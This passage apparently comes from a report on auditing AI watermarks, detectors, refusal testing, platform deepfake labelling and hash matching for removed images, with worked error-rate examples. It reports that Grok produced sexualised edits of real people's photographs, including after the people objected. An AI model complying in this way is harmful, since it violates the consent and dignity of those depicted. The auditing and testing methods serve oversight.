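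Suppose an investigator has 1,000 ordinary photographs and 300 images from a generator that marks all its output. They set the detector's threshold so that it flags 10 of the photographs, a false-positive rate of 1%, and then try a looser threshold that flags 50.

| Version of the 300 images | Recognised at 1% false positives | Recognised at 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 276 (92%) | 291 (97%) |
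| Compressed | 240 (80%) | 264 (88%) |
| Cropped | 150 (50%) | 204 (68%) |

A company could truthfully publish detection rates of 92% for original images and 68% for cropped ones without mentioning that it used a different threshold for each. *SynthID-Image* recommends a single threshold for all alterations, because a detector in public use has only one, and calls results from varying thresholds overly optimistic.

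Even a false-positive rate of 1% may be too high. If a newsroom checks 100,000 images and 2,000 of them came from the generator, a detector that recognises 80% of the generator's images will correctly flag 1,600. It will also wrongly flag 980 of the other 98,000, so 38% of the images it flags will be false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about ten.

Showing a false-positive rate that low takes many unmarked files. By the same rule as for clean tests, 299 files without a false alarm put the rate below 1%, but a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 files and one below 0.01% about 30,000. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that none of 200 non-AI images contained Google's SynthID watermark, which OpenAI now uses too. That shows only that the false-positive rate is below about 1.5%. The paper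 also reports the watermark in 36 of 200 AI images (18%). The watermark began to appear on 25 April 2026, within a week of the launch of a new OpenAI image model, so the 18% may partly reflect when the images were made.

False alarms can also inflate a provider's compliance rate. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested 25 configurations of openly available image watermarks. For every version of one watermark, TrustMark, the standard detector flagged 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. With such a detector, a generator that marks nothing could seem to mark up to about 15% of its output.

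Their remedy is to check for the specific hidden message that the provider embeds. If the message has 32 bits and the detector accepts only files in which at least 30 match, an unmarked image will pass about once in eight million times, assuming its bits behave like coin tosses. Kazempourradi and colleagues also found that the same detector could read different bits on two common types of processor, so investigators should record which type they used. Because altered copies of one image are clustered, as described earlier, the researchers count each original as a single case.

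An average error rate can hide differences between groups of people. In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven major watermark benchmarks and found that only one, for audio, reported results by language, sex and age. Its results showed more false positives for women's voices than for men's under some alterations to the audio. Test sets should therefore include several languages and a range of speakers, and reports should give the false positive and false negative rates for each group.

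### What ordinary handling does to marks

In July 2026, Reuters' *Meta’s AI detector fails on cropped AI images* described a simple test of this kind. Journalists made 40 images with Meta's Muse Image generator and ran them through Meta's detector. The detector verified all 40 originals but failed on 55% of them after cropping. The crops kept roughly a third to a half of each picture, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*.

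The test used 40 images, so the true failure rate for such crops could be between about 40% and 70%, and even 40% is bad. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. People often crop pictures that much, but the law doesn't specify how much cropping a mark must survive. Publishing the detection rate for several crop sizes avoids deciding which ones count as heavy.

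Text is harder to mark. As a language model chooses each word, the watermarking software slightly favours words picked out by a secret key, and a detector with the same key counts how often they appear. Longer passages give the detector more evidence. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of Google's text watermark on two freely downloadable models, using 500 questions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages.

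Near the Code of Practice's 200-token threshold, the detector missed about six in ten marked passages. The companies' own systems may do better, because this test used a simple scoring method and default settings.

Watermark detection was barely better than chance on computer code. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because a model often has little choice of words when writing code. Averaging results for prose and code would give an inaccurate detection rate for both.

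Editing weakens the signal further. Delbianco and colleagues' simulation replaced a tenth of the words in watermarked texts. The detector then confirmed the watermark in 90% of 3,200-token texts but only 24% of 200-token texts. Two-thirds of the 200-token texts gave inconclusive results.

They also set a detector's limits on unedited text so that it would wrongly rule out about 10% of marked texts. When they ran it on texts with 15% of the words changed, it wrongly ruled out between 80% and 99.8%. They conclude that providers should calibrate separately for edited text and report anything outside the tested range as inconclusive. This conflicts with Google's advice to use one threshold. Google's approach fits a compliance test better, because a detector can't determine what happened to a file before someone submitted it. But the simulation is a good reason to treat "no watermark found" in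 an edited text as no evidence either way.

### Detectors that providers control

If a detector finds no watermark in a newly generated file, the provider may not have added one, or the detector may have missed it. An investigator usually can't tell which, because the provider owns the only detector. Signed credentials avoid this problem because anyone can check them, but taking a screenshot usually removes them.

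In August 2026, when the EU and Californian rules took effect, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported a census run with WITNESS, a human rights organisation. The two organisations looked for public detectors from 13 companies and ran 243 tests. Seven companies seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

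The seven missing detectors are stronger evidence of a breach of Californian law than of EU law. Indicator chose companies with enough users to fall under the Californian law, which applied immediately. The EU's transition period had not yet ended.

Existing detectors cover only part of what the companies' AI tools make. As of September 2026, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a service of the European Broadcasting Union, OpenAI's detector accepted images and audio but not video. It could not recognise files that OpenAI's products made before the company adopted watermarks. Meta's detector accepted videos only up to 50 MB. Each detector recognises only its own company's content, so an investigator with a file of unknown origin has to try them one by one.

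Most public detectors also give a verdict but don't show the score behind it. Without the score, an outsider can't choose a threshold as in the worked example above, and can only measure both error rates at the company's threshold.

Anthropic announced in August that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text, and that a public detection interface would follow. Until the interface was available, outsiders could check the text for hidden characters, and Nemecek and colleagues report finding none. Outsiders couldn't measure how often the watermark worked or tell whether the company switched it off for code. Only an auditor with access to the keys could establish whether the company uses a separate key for each customer, which would let it trace a text to its user.

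Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release matched outputs with and without the watermark, a detector that reports its score, and the watermark's settings. Releasing the detector to everyone is risky, because anyone who can see the score can edit a file little by little until the mark disappears. Giving scores only to accredited researchers and regulators would remove most of that risk and still allow independent tests.

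General AI detectors, which look for typical traces of AI in any file, are not a substitute. The law requires the provider to mark the file, and even a perfect general detector would show only whether the file was AI-made, not whether it was marked. The detectors also make mistakes. NewsGuard gave five of them 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran in spring 2026. They called the photographs AI-made 13% of the time, and one tool did so for 40% of them. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that commercial detectors are about 95% accurate when nobody is trying to fool them, and free ones less than 70%. Chatbots can be unreliable too. In a test for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), ChatGPT failed to recognise a fake image that it had made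 moments earlier.

### What signatories of the EU's Code must test and disclose

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Indicator counts 82 that signed the part for providers. The Code's full text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), requires these providers to test their marks and detectors before launch and regularly afterwards, in conditions similar to real use.

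Providers have to measure error rates on their own marked output and on other content, across different lengths, sizes and subjects. They must repeat the measurements after recompression, cropping and screenshots, and after the paraphrasing, translation and attacks mentioned earlier, including attacks that copy a mark onto something else.

The Code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories use internal ones, and they don't have to publish the results. National authorities can request the compliance documents and access to the detector if they give reasons. So a signatory whose detector misses half of all cropped images has not clearly broken the Code, as long as it tested the detector on such images and can argue that nobody could reasonably do better.

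The commitments on access are more useful to outsiders. Signatories must offer a detector for every marking technique they use. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers get free access with no limit on the number of files, so they can test the 30,000 unmarked images they may need to check the false-positive rate. Users can download each result as a digitally signed record with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the file, which makes it hard for a company to dispute it later. Signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts for now, because short texts give unreliable results.

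### Testing whether a generator refuses

Refusal testing means asking a generator for material it should not produce and recording how often it refuses. Repeating each request matters because the EU's ban on systems that make intimate or child abuse images covers output that is foreseeable and reproducible. For example, an investigator might run 50 requests ten times each and get 20 barred images, a failure rate of 4%. If two requests produced all 20 images, the result is plainly reproducible because those requests worked every time. But if 20 requests worked only once each, the provider can argue that no particular result recurs.

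A generator may refuse a request, return an error, or produce a harmless version of what the user asked for. The investigator should count these separately, since an error may come from an outage rather than a safeguard. As with test reports, the investigator also needs lawful comparison cases, such as a request for an ordinary beach scene. Refusals also affect marking tests. Some generators in the 2025 survey refused to make a deepfake of a politician, so the researchers asked for a fake flood instead.

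In most countries, outsiders can't lawfully run this test for sexual images of children. A test that exposes a failure would create an illegal image, and researchers generally have no exemption, as with planted content. For sexual images of adults, the investigator can use volunteers who agree to appear in them. Without that consent, the test could be a crime. British law, for example, makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

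In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. Testers without this authorisation would still risk prosecution. The amendment did not require developers to submit their models, and the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be mandatory.

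A provider or regulator can do part of the testing without generating any images. Many generators use a filter that reads each request before the model starts, and the provider can check whether that filter blocks written requests while the image model is switched off. This test does not show what images the model would have made from the requests that got through.

### What outside counts of Grok's images showed

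In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X got its chatbot Grok to make sexualised versions of other people's photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. The group estimated that 3 million, or 65%, were sexualised, and that 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

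AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed another 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and that about 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. In the study described earlier, of Grok conversations from February and March, the figure was about 3%.

Random sampling error explains almost none of this spread. A sample of 20,000 is enough to estimate a share like 65% to within one percentage point. Even the estimate of 23,000, which is based on only about 100 images in the sample, has a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

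Most of the difference probably comes from what each group counted and when. The 65% includes images of people in swimwear and underwear. The campaign group did not look at the requests, so it couldn't tell whether the person had consented or whether the original photograph was already revealing. The 3% covers only images probably made without consent, and was measured after X restricted the feature.

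The counts showed within weeks, without the company's help, that the problem was enormous. They could not measure the refusal rate, because a refused request usually leaves no image to sample. They also did not include anything people made privately in Grok's own app.

After X announced restrictions in mid-January, nine Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualise the images, telling it that the people shown objected. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. If nothing had changed between the two rounds, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The test shows that the safeguards were still failing most of the time, but it doesn't establish that they had improved.

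## Checking whether platforms label AI content

People scrolling through a feed can't see the marks that AI generators add inside files, so they depend on AI labels, which are notices that AI made or altered the content. Platforms base most of their automatic labels on those marks. Viewers will therefore usually see a label only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives until the file reaches the platform, the platform reads the mark and adds a label, and the label appears where viewers will notice it.

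In this invented example, people make 1,000 AI images and post them on a social network:

| Step | Success rate | Images left | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The generator marks the file | 90% | 900 | Inspect the file straight after downloading it |
| The mark survives until upload | 80% | 720 | Inspect the file again after editing it or moving it to a phone |
| The platform reads the mark and adds a label | 85% | 612 | Upload files that still carry their marks |
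| The label appears where viewers see it | 95% | 581 | Open the post from another account, in the app and in a browser |

Each step works at least 80% of the time, but only 58% of the images end up with a label that people see (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95). An auditor who knows only this final rate can't tell which step needs fixing or who is responsible for it. Testing each step shows that the largest loss, 180 images, happens before upload. If every mark survived until upload, the final rate would be 73%, whereas perfect display would raise it only to 61%. The platform controls the last two steps, and its success rate is 81% (0.85 × 0.95).

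The second and third steps are hard to separate in practice. An app may compress a picture on the user's phone before sending it, and outsiders can't inspect what the platform receives. Uploading the same file from a phone and from a computer is the simplest way to find out whether this matters.

Some labels don't depend on marks, because creators can declare their own AI content and some platforms run software that looks for traces of AI. In September 2026, researchers at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen completed the study that found no way to filter the EU's database for labelling decisions. It also examined labelling on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In its sample, creators had added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. An audit should therefore record who applied each label whenever the platform shows it.

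### Known files or real posts

In a controlled upload test, the investigator generates files with AI, posts them and checks whether the platform labels them. The investigator knows the files are AI-made and can check beforehand for marks that identify them as such. But the files come from companies that mostly mark their output, and the investigator leaves the marks in place. The test therefore measures how well a platform labels content from cooperative users. It doesn't measure what happens when someone who wants to deceive people uses a generator that adds no marks, or takes a screenshot.

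A field sample is a set of posts that real people have published. It covers what viewers see, including copies of copies and content from tools that don't mark their output. But the investigator has to work out which posts were made with AI, and will miss the most convincing ones. The result also depends on how the investigator searched. Recent audits have used both designs, and their results differ too much for one design to replace the other.

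### Indicator's uploads

In Indicator's first upload test, in 2025, its journalists published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55% of images. TikTok labelled videos made with its in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

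For a second test in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool, the device used for uploading and the platform.

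The IPTC, a standards body for news media, attributes much of the pattern to the kind of mark each platform read. OpenAI and Google put their AI notice inside signed C2PA credentials, while Meta puts it in an ordinary metadata field that the IPTC defines. LinkedIn seemed to read only the signed credentials, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest looked for both kinds but could not handle Google's more complex version of the credentials, so it recognised OpenAI's and Meta's files but missed Google's.

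LinkedIn's 67% probably means that it labelled all the files from two companies and none from the third, in a test that divided its files about equally between them, so the figure isn't the chance that any given AI image would be labelled. LinkedIn would have scored 100% in a test with only OpenAI's files and 0% in one with only Meta's. Because the choice of generators largely determines the total, auditors should also publish results for each generator. Weighting the generators by how many people use them would bring the total closer to what happens on the platform.

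### Seventeen files on four platforms

The Maastricht and St. Gallen researchers tested more generators but fewer files. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers checked each file for metadata, C2PA credentials and the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's detectors recognise, and found machine-readable marks in 15. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

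They then posted the files from an empty account with standard settings, waited 24 hours, recorded any automatic label and deleted the posts. YouTube accepted only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads in all. The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Maastricht and St. Gallen, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
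| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |

The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads that carried a machine-readable mark (65%), which gives an estimate for the third step of the chain. They also labelled two of the seven Luma uploads, which had no such mark, so Instagram and YouTube evidently have some other way to recognise AI content.

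Google's Gemini was the only tool whose files every platform labelled. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files and YouTube missed OpenAI's video, although the files carried C2PA credentials, which both platforms say they read. X labelled the output of its own chatbot, Grok, but missed the image from Meta's generator.

Seventeen files are too few to rank platforms. X's 41% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 67%, and that is too narrow because the results are clustered by tool. X treated both files alike for all seven tools that had two, so the effective sample size was closer to ten than 17.

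### What happens to marks after upload

Before deleting the posts, the researchers downloaded the files again wherever the platform allowed it. The platforms' processing had removed most of the original marks, but not those that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors can find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI notice into the downloaded file, both in the metadata and as C2PA credentials. YouTube did so for some posts.

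A platform can label a video correctly and still strip its credentials, because it can read them as the file arrives and discard them afterwards. Copies of the video are then harder to label. Someone who saves an AI video from Instagram and posts it on TikTok usually uploads a file without the C2PA credentials that TikTok looks for, even if Instagram labelled the original. An investigator can test this by posting each file on one platform, downloading it and posting the copy on another. The difference between the two labelling rates shows how much labelling is lost when the credentials are stripped.

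The AI Act does not prohibit platforms from removing marks from AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which cover Article 50, only "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve them. Separate guidelines under the DSA, on protecting elections, recommend that labels stay attached when users reshare content.

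### Why Instagram scored 14% and then 82%

Neither chance nor the wider range of generators in September can explain the difference between Instagram's two results. Five of the September files came from the three companies that Indicator had tested, and Instagram labelled all five. If each file had still had only the March chance of a label, one in seven, Instagram would label all five about once in 17,000 tries. Even if that chance applied to each company's files as a group, so that Instagram labelled all of them or none, it would label all five about once in 340 tries.

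The most likely reason is that Instagram changed which metadata it checks. In March it seemed to check the IPTC field and ignore C2PA credentials, which would have kept it from labelling anything from Google or OpenAI. By September it was labelling both companies' files. The upload method may also have contributed, since Indicator found that the device affected the results, and the university researchers used one account and one set of standard settings.

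The two audits may also have counted labels differently. Instagram puts some labels only in the post's description, where a viewer has to click to find them, and the September study counted these. Based on its results for each file, six of Instagram's 14 labels and one of YouTube's five appear to be of this kind. Without these seven labels, Instagram's rate falls from 82% to 47% (8 of 17), and the rate for all four platforms falls from 61% to 49%.

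To measure change over time, an auditor needs to keep the generators, prompts, devices and definition of a label the same. Saving the original files also helps. Uploading last year's files again shows what the platform has changed, and uploading new files from the same tools shows the combined effect of changes to the platform and the generators.

Results also go out of date quickly. On 2 December 2026, Instagram and Facebook announced that creators must label realistic AI images, video and audio (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Instagram's earlier rule for creators had not covered images. Meta will limit the reach of posts that break the new rule and stop recommending accounts that break it repeatedly. The September figures can be a baseline for checking whether the new policy works.

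### Deciding which posts are deepfakes

Before they could measure labelling of real posts, the Maastricht and St. Gallen researchers needed a rule for which posts should have a label. They took it from the European Commission's guidelines, which break the legal definition of a deepfake into four criteria. Content has to meet all of them:

1. It shows persons, objects, places, entities (such as animals) or events.
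2. These exist, or could plausibly exist or have existed. An invented person in a realistic flood qualifies, and a dragon doesn't.
3. The content appreciably resembles them. It need not be identical.
4. It would falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful.

Content can be a deepfake even if the person who posted it did not mean to deceive anyone. The Commission also rejects the average viewer as the standard. If a deployer can foresee that children, older people or others with little experience of AI will see the content, it may be enough that the content would deceive them. This is nearly always foreseeable on an open social network, so the definition covers a great deal of content there.

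The table applies the criteria to examples that the guidelines give. The reasons follow the researchers' codebook, the written rules for their judgements.

| AI-made content | Deepfake? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of someone resembling a politician, giving a speech | Yes | Meets all four criteria |
| Elephant driving a car | No | Could not exist |
| Cartoon of a historical event | No | Doesn't closely resemble the real thing |
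| Film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie | No | Viewers expect such backgrounds in films |

The researchers counted a post as AI-made or manipulated only if it showed clear signs of it, such as impossible shadows. But when judging whether it would deceive, they imagined a viewer with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed, and they answered yes when in doubt. They ignored any AI notice within the picture or caption. A clearly labelled fake arguably fools nobody, so considering these notices would have excluded every creator who disclosed properly.

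They also counted manipulation by any technique, which fits the DSA's passage on marking deepfakes better than the AI Act, which covers only deepfakes made with AI. The choice made little difference, since 72 of the 75 deepfakes they found were probably AI-made.

### How many real deepfakes carry a label

At the end of August 2026, the researchers collected 10,722 public posts by searching the four platforms from new accounts. Fifteen of their search terms concerned subjects where a fake could do public harm, such as "war", "police" and "politician". The other five were about AI, such as "aigenerated". They then drew 500 posts at random, 125 from each platform, with 400 of the 500 coming from the risk terms and 100 from the AI terms.

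Three of the researchers judged the first 50 posts together, and pairs of them judged the rest. The two members of a pair agreed 84% of the time on the overall verdict of whether a post was a deepfake. Some of that agreement is chance, since two people who each answer yes at random half the time would agree on 50% of posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance (34 points) by the maximum possible above chance (50 points). The result was 0.68, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pairs agreed least often on whether the content closely resembled something real (78%), and the researchers settled all disagreements by discussion.

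This level of agreement is respectable, but trained people with a detailed codebook still disagreed on one verdict in six. A platform's moderators or a court could reasonably judge some posts differently. Other auditors should publish their agreement figures and, ideally, the labelling rate they measured with and without the disputed posts.

The 400 posts from the risk terms included 43 deepfakes (11%). Of these, 14 (33%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 48%) had a label in the platform's standard format, added by either the platform or the creator. The deepfakes in the whole sample that showed view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

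The researchers were cautious in judging which posts were made with AI, and nobody can determine how this affected the 33% labelling rate. They couldn't decide on 14 posts. If all of these had been unlabelled deepfakes from the risk terms, the rate would have been 25% (14 of 57). Five posts that they marked as unclear or showing no sign of AI did carry an AI label, so either the platforms had information that careful inspection could not reveal, or the labels were wrong.

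Labelling was much more common among posts found by searching for AI terms. People who tag a video "madewithai" are probably more willing to declare that it is AI-generated, and less likely to have removed the marks. Such searches do find deepfakes, which made up 32 of those 100 posts, but they favour the creators who are most open about using AI. An auditor who wants the labelling rate for potentially harmful fakes should report these posts separately from the rest.

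The 33% for risky posts is well below the 61% for uploads, as expected, because real posts include copies without marks, output from tools that never added any, and videos from before the platforms read credentials. The two figures suggest that platforms could label considerably more AI content by reading every standard mark, but that much deepfake content would still go unlabelled. They don't show how much, because the researchers couldn't recover the history of each post.

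The comparison between platforms is weak. Labelling rates ranged from 20% to 50%, but each platform had only about 11 risky deepfakes, so one or two posts could change the order. The posts also differed in age, with about 95% of those collected on X dating from 2026, compared with 60% on YouTube. To estimate a 33% labelling rate to within about ten percentage points, an auditor would need around 85 deepfakes per platform. Since 11% of the posts in this sample were such deepfakes, the auditor would have to inspect about 800 posts on each platform, with two people judging every post.

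The researchers also counted labels in the full collection of 10,722 posts, where nobody had judged what was AI-made. Labels appeared on 34% of posts on Instagram, 21% on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. Because the total includes authentic posts, these figures don't show what share of AI content each platform labels. X's 5% could mean that X misses most AI content or that it had less to label.

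The sample leaves out posts that platforms had already taken down, so it can't show how much harmful AI content they remove. When the researchers checked again two to four weeks later, only four of the deepfakes had gone, which suggests that the unlabelled ones weren't about to disappear.

### Labels on authentic pictures

A platform that put an AI label on every post would score 100% in both kinds of audit described so far. To measure wrong labels, an audit also needs to include authentic content.

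Platforms sometimes put AI labels on images that AI did not generate. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a real photograph of a street in Istanbul that Instagram labelled because someone had removed a speck of dust with an AI tool in Photoshop. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reported that Instagram was labelling pictures whose backgrounds people had removed with the design program Canva, while missing AI-generated images.

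The label on the Istanbul photograph was correct in the sense that the picture had been edited with AI. But the European Commission's guidelines say that removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor an edit to turn a photograph into a deepfake, so removing a speck of dust surely is too. An auditor therefore has to decide whether a label is wrong when no AI was involved or when the law and the platform's rules didn't call for one. An auditor can avoid this choice by recording, for each picture, both whether AI was involved and whether a label was required.

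The test set should include AI images, untouched photographs, and photographs with small edits such as colour correction or background removal. The edited photographs matter because a platform that catches more AI images may also label more photographs, which makes its label less useful to viewers. Suppose Platform E labels 90 of 100 AI images and 40 of 100 lightly edited photographs, while Platform F labels 75 of the AI images and 2 of the photographs. In a feed of 100 AI images and 900 lightly edited photographs, Platform E would apply 450 labels, 360 of them (80%) to photographs. Platform F would apply 93, 18 of them (19%) to photographs.

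People also need a way to get a wrong label removed. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of the policies of 40 platforms, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered appeals for human-made content mislabelled as AI. Larger platforms have since begun to offer remedies. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says that creators can change the status of a video that its new detection software has labelled by mistake, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or its C2PA credentials mark it as entirely AI-made. Meta's December announcement also promises a review on request.

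Tests of a platform's process for correcting labels need to cover both wrong and correct labels. An investigator can contest a wrong label on a genuine photograph and time the response, then try to remove a correct label from an AI video that has no credentials. If the correct label is as easy to remove as the wrong one, some creators will use the process to hide their use of AI. YouTube's exception for content with reliable marks limits this, but only for files whose marks survived.

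### Labels that viewers don't see

The last step of the chain, checking that people can see the label, is the easiest to test but also the easiest to forget, because a label may exist in the page's code without being visible. Under the European Commission's guidelines, information isn't clear if people can easily overlook it, for instance because it sits under layers of menus, and a notice at the start of a video isn't enough when people are likely to join partway through.

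In 2025 the non-profit AI Forensics found in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* that Instagram's official label did not appear on its website, and in the app it often appeared only after a second click. By August 2026 the website showed labels too, according to the Maastricht and St. Gallen researchers. Even so, viewers could see only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's without opening the description, compared with all of them on TikTok and X.

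A label in the description isn't always a fault. Since May 2026, YouTube has placed the label for realistic AI content under the player, or on the video itself for Shorts. It still puts the label in the description for animated or slightly altered content, which often isn't a deepfake. The useful figure is therefore the share of deepfakes with a directly visible label. To calculate it, an auditor has to record both whether each post is a deepfake and where its label appears. Checking each post in the feed, on its own page, in the app and in a browser takes a few minutes and would have revealed that Instagram's labels were missing on the web.

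Viewers may also see a label and ignore it. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, tested several kinds of label on AI content in an imitation of Facebook. Small labels had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted or shared a post. Only a label that covered the whole screen until the viewer dismissed it significantly reduced exposure, and no platform uses one. This finding doesn't make small labels unlawful, because European law requires labels that people can notice and understand but doesn't require them to change behaviour. However, a platform could score perfectly in every test here and still protect few people from deception.

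### From a labelling rate to a compliance rate

The Maastricht and St. Gallen researchers say their study does not assess legal compliance because outsiders can't see everything a platform does, such as its detection systems, the content it deletes and its exchanges with regulators. They also say the DSA's expectations for labelling are still open to interpretation, and they had to borrow their definition from guidelines on a different law.

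The 33% is therefore a labelling rate, the share of deepfakes with a label. A compliance rate for the AI Act would cover only deepfakes from professional users, so an auditor needs to know whether a professional user posted each one. The European Commission counts any activity that regularly brings a person economic benefit as professional, so an influencer who regularly earns money from AI videos is a professional user.

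The share of deepfakes that carry a label can differ from the compliance rate, because the duty to disclose doesn't cover private individuals. Suppose an audit finds 200 deepfakes, of which 66 (33%) are labelled. Professional users, meaning businesses and people who earn money from their accounts, posted 80 of them and labelled 44, so the compliance rate is 55%. Private individuals posted the other 120 and labelled 22. If professional users had labelled only 10 and private individuals 56, the labelling rate would still have been 33%, but the compliance rate would have been 13%.

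The numerator should include posts that disclose AI use in the content itself, since deployers may do that instead of using the platform's labelling tool, which is also acceptable if it produces a clear notice. Of the 141 posts in the study that were AI-made or computer-rendered, 31 had some visible marking in the content. On 14 of these, the only marking was a small Gemini symbol in a corner, which many viewers wouldn't recognise. An auditor who counts only platform labels will therefore fail some creators who did disclose, but counting every logo will pass some who didn't.

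A platform's only duty regarding deepfakes that other people post is to reduce systemic risks under the DSA. If it labels a third of them, a regulator can reasonably ask what it does about the rest and which standard marks its software can't read.

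## Measuring whether removed content comes back

After a platform deletes an image, anyone who saved a copy can post it again. Compliance rates and removal times don't capture this because they only track content until it is deleted. Investigators therefore also need the re-upload rate, which is the share of attempts to repost removed content that succeed.

The UK government wants platforms to automatically delete every new upload of an image after a victim reports it once. That requires software that recognises copies, and platforms mostly use hash matching for this.

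### How software recognises a copy

Hash matching can be exact or perceptual. Exact matching takes four steps:

1. Software runs the removed file through a formula that turns it into a short string of characters, the hash.
2. The platform adds the hash to a list. It doesn't need to keep the image.
3. Software calculates the hash of every new upload with the same formula.
4. If the new hash is on the list, the platform blocks the upload or sends it to a moderator.

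Changing a single bit of a file gives it a completely different hash. Exact matching therefore almost never flags the wrong picture, but it misses any copy that someone has edited or an app has recompressed.

A perceptual hash describes what the picture looks like. One common system is PDQ, which Facebook released to the public in 2019. It works like this:

1. Software shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values, which discards colour and fine detail.
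2. It describes this small picture as a mixture of 256 coarse patterns of light and dark.
3. For each pattern, it writes 1 if the pattern is stronger than the median and 0 if it isn't. These 256 digits are the hash.
4. It compares two hashes by counting the positions where they differ, a number called the Hamming distance.
5. If the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold, it reports a match.

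The PDQ hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half of their 256 positions, or 128. PDQ's developers recommend a match threshold of 30. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million photographs. The average distance was 128 and the standard deviation about 8, so two random photographs will hardly ever match at 30. False matches come mainly from pictures that resemble each other.

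This invented example shows what happens when a platform changes the threshold:

| Picture compared with the removed image | Distance | Threshold 10 | Threshold 30 | Threshold 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recompressed copy | 2 | Match | Match | Match |
| Lightly edited copy | 26 | No match | Match | Match |
| More heavily edited copy | 44 | No match | No match | Match |
| Different picture with a similar layout | 40 | No match | No match | Match |

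No threshold catches all three copies without also catching the different picture. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection for training AI, reports this problem with an older system called pHash. At looser thresholds, pHash grouped real duplicates with unrelated pictures that had a similar layout. It even matched some unrelated pictures whose 64-digit hashes differed in only one position.

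### How many altered copies the systems catch

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten Australian police investigations into child abuse. The table compares their results with two later tests. The tests used different thresholds and alterations, so the table doesn't show which system is better.

| Test | System and setting | Copies | Recognised |
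| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalins and colleagues | PDQ, threshold 30 | Saved in another file format | 99.96% |
| Dalins and colleagues | PDQ, threshold 30 | A large visible change | Just under half |
| McKeown and Buchanan | PDQ, identical hashes only | Heavily recompressed | 23% |
| McKeown and Buchanan | Apple's NeuralHash, identical hashes only | Heavily recompressed | 49% |
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | Best AI model open to commercial use | Many kinds of alteration | 65.0% |
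| Kazempourradi and colleagues | Best AI model trained on non-commercial data | Many kinds of alteration | 75.5% |

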